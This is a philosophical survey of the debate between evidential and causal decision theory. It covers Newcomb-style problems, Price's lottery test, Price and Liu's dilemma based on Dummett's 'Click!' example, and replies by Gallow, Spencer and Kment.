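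An Evidentialist facing the brain scanner might object that, unlike someone in a lottery, she is making up her own mind, and that nearly everyone who chose to take one box found a million in it. Price can tell her to ignore this record only if she must regard her choice as uncaused while she deliberates. If she believes that her brain state is causing her choice, the record still looks like evidence. Price acknowledges that his account ties causation to free will, which is uncomfortable if only one of them survives philosophical scrutiny.

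Real lotteries would also be fallible, since an unnoticed common cause might link the draw to the outcome, or randomising might affect the result. In Nozick's original story, the predictor penalises people who choose at random, so you could not use a lottery there to learn what happens to people who decide for themselves.

### News about your act and the world together

The test is harder to apply when an oracle's message describes both your act and the world. In Gallow's sticker case, you may put a sticker on your own present or your sister's, and the oracle says that the present you mark holds the toy. Under Hitchcock's rule, you first suppose that you perform an act, and only then take the message into account. Four cases are equally likely at the outset, since either present may hold the toy and either may get the sticker. If you suppose that you mark your own, two cases remain, and the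 message rules out the one in which your sister has the toy. Likewise, if you suppose that you mark hers, she is certain to have it. If the toy is worth 1 to you and the coal in the other present 0, marking your own is worth 1 and marking hers 0.

CDT takes the two steps in the opposite order. You first use the message to narrow the possibilities to two, each with probability one half: you mark your own present and have the toy, or you mark your sister's and she has it. You then ask what would happen if you put the sticker elsewhere. The toy would stay where it is, so each act is worth one half.

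Gallow defends this order by comparing the sticker with an ordinary prediction. A predictor put $100 in each of two boxes if she predicted that you would take the left one, and $10 in each if she predicted that you would take the right one. Hitchcock agrees with CDT that you have no reason to prefer the left box, because both boxes always hold the same amount. Gallow sees no reason to judge the sticker differently just because the information comes from an oracle.

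Gallow holds that if you had marked your sister's present, the toy would still have been where Santa put it. One could object that the oracle's message came before your choice, so the oracle would still have said that the marked present holds the toy, and your sister would have had it. But your choice also helped to cause the message, so Gallow denies that everything in the choice's causal past can stay fixed.

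The lottery test supports both sides, depending on which households are counted. Suppose a lottery places the sticker in 400 households, 100 in each of the four cases. Across all 400, you have the toy half the time wherever the sticker goes. In the 200 households told that the marked present holds the toy, you always have it when the sticker is on your present and never when it is on your sister's.

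Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, used a case of this kind to show that Evidentialists can end up poorer than Causalists. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. You must make one of these bets. Before you choose, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. If you are told it will win, EDT recommends the Red Sox because winning $2 is better than winning $1. If you are told it will lose, EDT again recommends the Red Sox because losing $1 is better than losing $2. An Evidentialist therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game. Arntzenius's Causalist always bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents.

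The table shows what would happen if a lottery assigned the bets in 1,000 games.

| Predictor's message | 500 bets on the Yankees | 500 bets on the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| "You will win" | 450 bets, each gaining $1 | 50 bets, each gaining $2 |
| "You will lose" | 50 bets, each losing $2 | 450 bets, each losing $1 |
| Average over both messages | Gain of $0.70 | Loss of $0.70 |

The Red Sox are the better bet in each of the first two rows and the worse bet overall, because bets on the Yankees mostly fall in the winning row. Over all 1,000 games, the Yankees win 90% of the time whichever team the lottery picks. Among players who hear that they will win, the Yankees always win for those who bet on them and never for those who bet on the Red Sox.

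In *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, Ahmed and Price (2011) objected that the example is subtly incoherent given Dummett's conditions for believing in influence over the past, and that it averages returns over the wrong population of acts. Wells explains the second objection by pointing out that EDT never recommends a bet at a time when you expect it to do worse. Before the message, you expect bets on the Red Sox to do worse, but EDT does not yet recommend them. After the message, EDT recommends them, and you expect them to do better than bets on the Yankees.

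Wells also objects that Arntzenius's Causalist must have no credences about which bet she will make. Suppose she has such credences and hears that she will lose. If she is at least one-third confident that she will back the Yankees, she no longer prefers that bet, because the news is then evidence that they will lose. Price cannot easily use this objection, because he himself denies that deliberating agents have such credences.

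The reply succeeds if the relevant population is the people who have heard the same message. Ahmed later defended that choice by arguing that the comparison should depend on what the agent can foresee from her evidence when she acts. Schwarz objects that this is EDT's own standard, so it cannot be used to argue for EDT. He would compare only people for whom everything outside their control is the same, but admits that this standard favours CDT and that he has no neutral argument for it. Price meant his lottery test to give the two sides common ground, but in these cases it does so only if they first agree on whom to count.

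Wells devised another case in which a reflective Evidentialist does worse even though everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. You may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, with no extra benefit. A predictor who has foreseen your choice turns a light on if the box holds the cheque and you will take it for free, and off if it holds the bill and you will pay. Otherwise, a second coin toss decides whether the light is on. If the light is on, paying is evidence that the box holds the cheque. If it is off, taking the box for free is evidence that it holds the bill. EDT therefore tells you to pay whether the light is on or off.

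Knowing this, an Evidentialist will give up $2,000 in advance to avoid looking at the light. She then takes the box for free and has an average net loss of $1,000, while a Causalist looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000. Price's lottery would remove the correlation if the predictor scanned brains, and he could then side with the Causalist. But if the predictor were a seer, the correlation would remain among people who have seen the same light.

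Stern's birthweight problem is more awkward for EviCausalism because it involves a genetic condition. An oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. The cause may be smoking or a genetic condition, and the baby's prospects are better if the cause is smoking. Suppose a lottery assigns 500 women to smoke and 500 to abstain. In each group, 50 babies have the condition, which always makes them underweight, and smoking makes 40% of the other babies underweight. The condition affects 10% of all babies in each group, but among underweight babies it affects 50 of the smokers' 230 and all 50 of the abstainers'. If we count only women who have heard the oracle's prediction, EviCausalism implies that smoking prevents the genetic condition. This is as absurd as saying that a smoker could get rid of the cancer gene by abstaining.

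Price could appeal to Dummett's condition again. A genetic test might show that the baby does not have the medical condition, and the woman could then defy the oracle by not smoking, so she cannot rely on the news while she deliberates. But someone who looked inside the opaque box could defy the seer in the same way. If the possibility of a test is enough to set aside the birthweight problem, the possibility of opening the box is enough to set aside Newcomb's problem.

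## Price and Liu's dilemma for causal decision theory

A Causalist need not accept EviCausalism, since Price offers it as only one of two ways to use the word "causation". Price and Liu ask what she will put in its place. They model their question on the one in Plato's *Euthyphro*, whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or it is pious because they love it. An objectivist about causation holds that it is rational to do A for the sake of B because A causes B, while a subjectivist holds that A counts as a cause of B because it would be rational to do A for the sake of B.

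### Saying "Click!"

Price and Liu's main example comes from Dummett's 1954 paper. In it, you find that whenever you say "Click!" before opening an envelope, the letter inside is not a bill. You keep this up for several months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would then be rational to say "Click!" in order that the letter should not be a bill.

Dummett anticipated the objection that the envelope either already contains a bill or does not, so saying the word is either useless or unnecessary. He answered that the word might have prevented anyone from sending a bill the day before, so it need not turn a bill into a letter from a friend. Someone might also ask why you should gather evidence about the letter when you could open it. Dummett replied that this evidence is "not merely collected but brought about".

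In Dummett's story, saying "Click!" is free. Price and Liu turn the story into a Newcomb problem by charging you two pence each time you say it. As an invented example, suppose that a bill costs you 100 pence, that 30% of the letters you open in silence are bills, and that none of the letters you open after saying "Click!" are bills.

| Your choice | The letter is a bill | The letter is not a bill |
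|---|---|---|
| Say "Click!" | −102 pence | −2 pence |
| Stay silent | −100 pence | 0 |

The evidential expected values favour paying:

V(say "Click!") = −2

V(stay silent) = −100 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = −30

For a Causalist who thinks the word has no influence on yesterday's post, the probability of a bill is the same number, β, for both acts:

U(say "Click!") = −100β − 2

U(stay silent) = −100β

Silence is better by two pence whatever β is. Yet over 100 letters, someone who always pays spends 200 pence, while someone who never pays spends about 3,000. Always paying would still cost less with different figures, as long as bills average more than two pence per letter.

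In 1954 Dummett held that a cause starts a process and that its effects are later stages of it. He therefore called the connection between the word and the letter "quasi-causation". By 1964 he had dropped the "quasi" and argued that, in an exceptional case, a person could bring about a past event in the same sense as a future one. His view of what to do had not changed, but the new wording changes what CDT recommends. A Causalist should pay her tuppence if "Click!" causes the absence of bills, but save it if "Click!" only quasi-causes their absence.

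### The two horns

Price and Liu build the dilemma from this disagreement:

1. Dummett and the Causalist agree about how often bills arrive, but disagree about whether "Click!" prevents them. CDT gives no advice until they settle this, so the Causalist needs a test for causation.
2. Suppose her test makes no mention of rational choice. For example, she might insist that no cause comes after its effect. "Click!" then fails the test and CDT recommends silence, but she has to explain why someone who wants fewer bills should let this test decide what to do.
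3. Suppose instead that her test is rational choice itself. Whether "Click!" prevents bills then depends on whether it is rational to say it, and CDT cannot tell her that.

As Price and Liu put it, she has "an equation with too many variables". An objectivist could try a different test, but Price and Liu think one can always imagine a reliable correlation that fails it and still seems worth using. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's claim that causal laws distinguish effective strategies from ineffective ones doesn't help, because Dummett and the Causalist disagree about whether paying for "Click!" is an effective strategy.

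Price and Liu expect the subjectivist horn to lead to one-boxing. A subjectivist cannot explain rationality in causal terms without circularity, so "presumably" only the Evidentialist's account remains. This step is weaker than the rest, because a Causalist could start from a principle that mentions no causes, such as that you should do what a friend who could see into the opaque box would want you to do. That principle favours two-boxing. If subjectivism is true, then, we cannot settle Newcomb's problem by appealing to CDT, but it does not follow that EDT's answer is right.

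### Smith and Jones

An objectivist might look for her test in the standard reply to the argument from riches, which is that taking both boxes would have made the one-boxer $1,000 richer. Such counterfactuals seem to bear directly on choice, because people care about what they would have got.

Price and Liu apply the dilemma to counterfactuals too, using a story Dummett told in 1986. A psychologist predicts how many of two boxes a person will open, and puts £1,000 in each if the prediction is one, or £10 in each if it is two. Smith reasons that two boxes must hold twice as much as one, opens both and gets £20. Jones, who intends to open only one, calls him a fool. Smith replies that he would have got no more than £10 from a single box. Jones could retort that if Smith had opened only one, the psychologist would already have put £1,000 in each.

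Dummett did not press this retort. He accepted that Smith might better understand how we use such sentences, but said this would not make Jones foolish when he opened one box and collected £1,000. Price and Liu think Dummett conceded too much. One might hold that an act is irrational if you know beforehand that, once you have done it, you would have done better by doing something else. On that view, Dummett cannot concede the counterfactual to Smith and still say that Jones chose rationally. Price and Liu think he should defend Jones's counterfactual.

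Causalists will call Jones's claim a "backtracking" conditional, one that reasons from a choice back to what must have led up to it. Price and Liu reply that the term is ambiguous. Jones does reason backwards in time, but the dispute is over whether he also reasons from an effect to its cause. If the Causalist rules out his conditional because it changes the past, she has to explain why that should matter to someone deciding what to do. Horgan noticed in 1981 that Causalists always defend their decision rule by returning to the claim that you would have done better by choosing otherwise. Price and Liu go further and dispute that claim.

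Dummett's psychologist is not the best predictor for Price and Liu's purpose because, as Price concedes, realistic predictors fail when choices are random. If Smith had tossed a coin and opened one box because it landed heads, he would have had no reason to expect £1,000 inside. Jones's counterfactual is more plausible when the predictor foresees the choice itself, or when, as in "Click!", nobody can find an ordinary explanation of the correlation.

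### The Dummettian Evidentialist

Some correlations are clearly useless, and Price and Liu want an Evidentialist who can admit this without first accepting the Causalist's view of what causes what. They call her the Dummettian Evidentialist, or Devi. In every Newcomb problem, Devi starts by favouring one-boxing or its equivalent and asks the Causalist why that choice won't make her rich.

In the smoking gene case, the Causalist can answer that people who give up smoking to avoid cancer get it just as often as smokers do. Devi can accept this claim about how such people fare without agreeing with the Causalist about causes, so she smokes.

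In other cases the Causalist can say only that Devi will get rich but would have been richer if she had taken both boxes. Devi replies with a different account of the causal facts, on which taking both boxes would have made her poorer. Stipulating that causation works in the usual way doesn't help the Causalist, because she then has to explain why causation in that sense should guide choice. If it is unclear who would get rich, Devi doesn't count the case as evidence against her method.

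Devi's method can conflict with Price's lottery test. Suppose a brain scanner recognises people who reason as she does. She will find the million, so her own rule gives her no reason to concede. But two-boxing does better when a lottery assigns the choices after the scan, so Price would take both boxes. The Causalist can point this out to Devi without relying on any disputed causal claim. She must then either take both boxes or explain why the lottery should not influence her.

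Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes realistic predictors of this kind, which use ordinary statistical patterns and are accurate enough for EDT to favour one box. Neal thinks it is plain that we should take both boxes once we picture such a predictor at work. Neal stipulates that the predictor cannot see the future and that nothing a player thinks can affect a box that is already full or empty. Devi would not accept the stipulation as a reason for two-boxing, but she would find the lottery harder to dismiss, because a pattern linking people's histories to their decisions would not hold for choices made at random.

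Neal treats nearly perfect prediction differently, arguing that it would require the predictor to simulate the player's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, you cannot tell whether you are the player or the simulation, and the simulation's choice determines what goes into the box. Neal concludes that CDT itself then recommends taking only one box.

### The parallel with chance

Price and Liu hope that Causalists will find subjectivism more acceptable once they compare causation with chance. The Principal Principle appears to be about belief and CDT about action. But Lewis and the philosopher D. H. Mellor both understood a credence as a tendency to act. Price and Liu therefore divide both principles into a rule for credences and a rule for acting on them:

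| Principle | Rule for credences | Rule for acting on them |
|---|---|---|
| Principal Principle | Match your credences to what you believe about chances | Leonard Savage's decision theory |
| CDT | Match your conditional credences to what you believe about causal dependence | Peter Fishburn's conditional version of Savage's theory (1964) |

The conditional credences in the second row describe how a person acts, whatever her reasons. With the invented figures for "Click!", someone who would pay up to 30 pence to say the word acts as though saying it lowers the probability of a bill from 30% to zero, while someone who would pay nothing acts as though saying it makes no difference. Evidentialists and Causalists can accept both descriptions and still disagree about which person is rational.

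On this picture, beliefs about causes guide action much as beliefs about chances do. Lewis told his opponents not to call anything "chance" until they had shown how knowing about it could constrain rational credence. Price and Liu make the same demand of objectivists about causation.

Price and Liu also imagine a hardliner, like Price's gambler, who bets on heads even though a crystal ball shows tails. Lewis and Hall would both tell her not to. They cannot base this advice on the Principal Principle, since they disagree about whether it applies and about what the chances are. Price and Liu infer that both rely on an idea of rational action that is prior to any theory of chance. Price and Liu knew of nobody who held the hardline view about chance, but they regarded its counterpart for causation as orthodox.

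Bourne and Caddick Bourne have since called the hardline view viable, in reply to Price's earlier paper. They suggest that a Causalist could bet on heads in the crystal-ball games and say, as Lewis did of Newcomb's problem, that the games reward irrationality. They also think it doesn't matter that Price's one-boxer denies she would have been richer with both boxes. Two-boxers have always denied that they would have been richer with one box, and neither denial gives the other side a reason to change its standards.

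This makes the Causalist consistent, but she will win far less than people who bet on tails. Bourne and Caddick Bourne accept the objectivist horn and admit that the position is uncomfortable, but they don't explain why the hardliner should prefer the chances to better information. Causalists need not accept this position, since Gallow's version of CDT tells them to bet on tails.

In *Chance as a Guide to Life*, Bradley supports part of the parallel. Bradley starts from the rule that, if two acts have the same two possible outcomes, one should choose the act that gives the better outcome the higher conditional chance. With weak assumptions about rational preference, this rule implies a version of the Principal Principle, but the Principle does not imply the rule. Bradley therefore also treats guiding action as central to chance, and sides with Hall on crystal balls.

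However, Bradley shows that EDT and CDT must agree only when the agent knows the conditional chances. If she doesn't, an Evidentialist weights each hypothesis about them by her credence in it given the act, while a Causalist uses her unconditional credence. On the usual view of Newcomb's problem, the chance that the million is in the box is already either 0 or 1, and the agent doesn't know which. So Evidentialists and Causalists can agree about how known chances should guide choice and still disagree about whether to take one box or both.

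### How Causalists can answer

Two reviewers discussed Price and Liu's chapter, which appeared in a volume edited by Arif Ahmed. One of them, Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, reads it as a defence of an agency theory of causation, on which C causes E when it would be rational to choose C if E were all you wanted. Gallow points out that what Price and Liu call "Newcomb's problem" does not fit the definitions that Joyce and José Luis Bermúdez give in the same volume. Both definitions require EDT and CDT to disagree, but the two theories agree if the choice causes the prediction. This is correct, but it does not answer the dilemma, because a player who knows the predictor's record still has to work out which kind of problem she is facing.

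In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of the volume, Spencer suggests how an objectivist could remove the mystery. The objectivist could say that a rational person maximises the expected "actual value" of her choice, and define the actual value of an act as the value that would result if she performed it. Taking both boxes would yield $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever it contains, so she should expect more actual value from taking both. Spencer leaves open whether this causal conception of actual value is defensible.

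This proposal assumes the counterfactuals at issue, since Jones would dispute the claim about what two boxes would yield. Another case in Spencer's review raises a different difficulty. You may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If a reliable predictor foresaw that you would take one of the boxes, he put $100 in the other. If he foresaw that you would take the envelope, he tossed a coin to decide which box would hold the $100. Someone who thinks the $100 is equally likely to be in either box expects each to yield $50, so on the proposed account she should take a box. But people who take a box almost always get nothing, and Spencer reports a strong intuition in favour of the envelope. This case casts doubt on the account even if everyone agrees that the choice has no influence on what the boxes contain.

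Gallow tries to explain why one-boxing is tempting, using the two boxes that always hold equal amounts: $100 each if the predictor foresaw that you would take the left one, and $10 each otherwise. An Evidentialist who is certain that the prediction is accurate values the left box at $100 and the right one at $10, so she would pay up to $90 to take the left. For a Causalist whose credence that she will take the left box is c, each box is worth

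100c + 10(1 − c) = 10 + 90c

As she leans towards the left box, she expects more money in both boxes. Gallow thinks we mistake this control over our beliefs for control over what is in the boxes. If you pay $50 for the left box, a friend who can see $100 in each will think you have wasted your money, just as you thought your sister was wasting hers on the sticker.

Gallow stipulates that your choice has no influence on the money, which begs the question against Price. But the friend's judgement does not depend on that stipulation. Once she knows what the boxes contain, EDT and CDT rank your options the same way. The Causalist therefore has an argument that doesn't appeal to the direction of time, provided that you should do what your better-informed friend would want. An Evidentialist will reject this condition and can point out that people who pay $50 for the left box go home with $50, while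 people who take the right one for nothing go home with $10.

Kment defends this kind of deference more fully in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. Kment argues that you should aim to judge your options as you would if you knew every fact that your decision does not affect, and that considering possibilities in which those facts are different is a form of wishful thinking. This addresses the objectivist horn directly, because it gives a decision-maker a reason to care about what she can and cannot affect.

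Kment does not use the idea to defend standard CDT, which fails in a bet Ahmed devised. In this bet, you are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do. You can raise your arm or keep it down, and either way you are betting on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws guarantee you will keep it down.

| Your choice | P is true | P is false |
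|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Standard CDT recommends raising your arm, because you have no influence on the past or the laws, and raising it pays $9 more whether P is true or false. But if you raise your arm, P is false and you lose $1, and if you keep it down, P is true and you win $1. Kment agrees with Ahmed that you should keep it down.

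Kment solves the problem by assessing each act on the assumption that the facts you do not affect leave it possible. In Newcomb's problem, someone who is certain that those facts determine her choice should then take one box, as EDT recommends, but someone who is certain that the facts leave both choices open should take two, even if the facts give one choice a 99.99% chance. Kment accepts that the advice changes this suddenly.

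Like Gallow, Kment stipulates that there is no backward causation in Newcomb's problem. Devi could accept the rule about unaffected facts but deny that yesterday's post is unaffected when she says "Click!". An objectivist can reply that nobody ever affects the past, but she still needs a reason not to pay for "Click!". She cannot simply say that silence is better whatever the envelope contains, because raising your arm is also better whatever the past was like, yet anyone who raises it is certain to lose a dollar.
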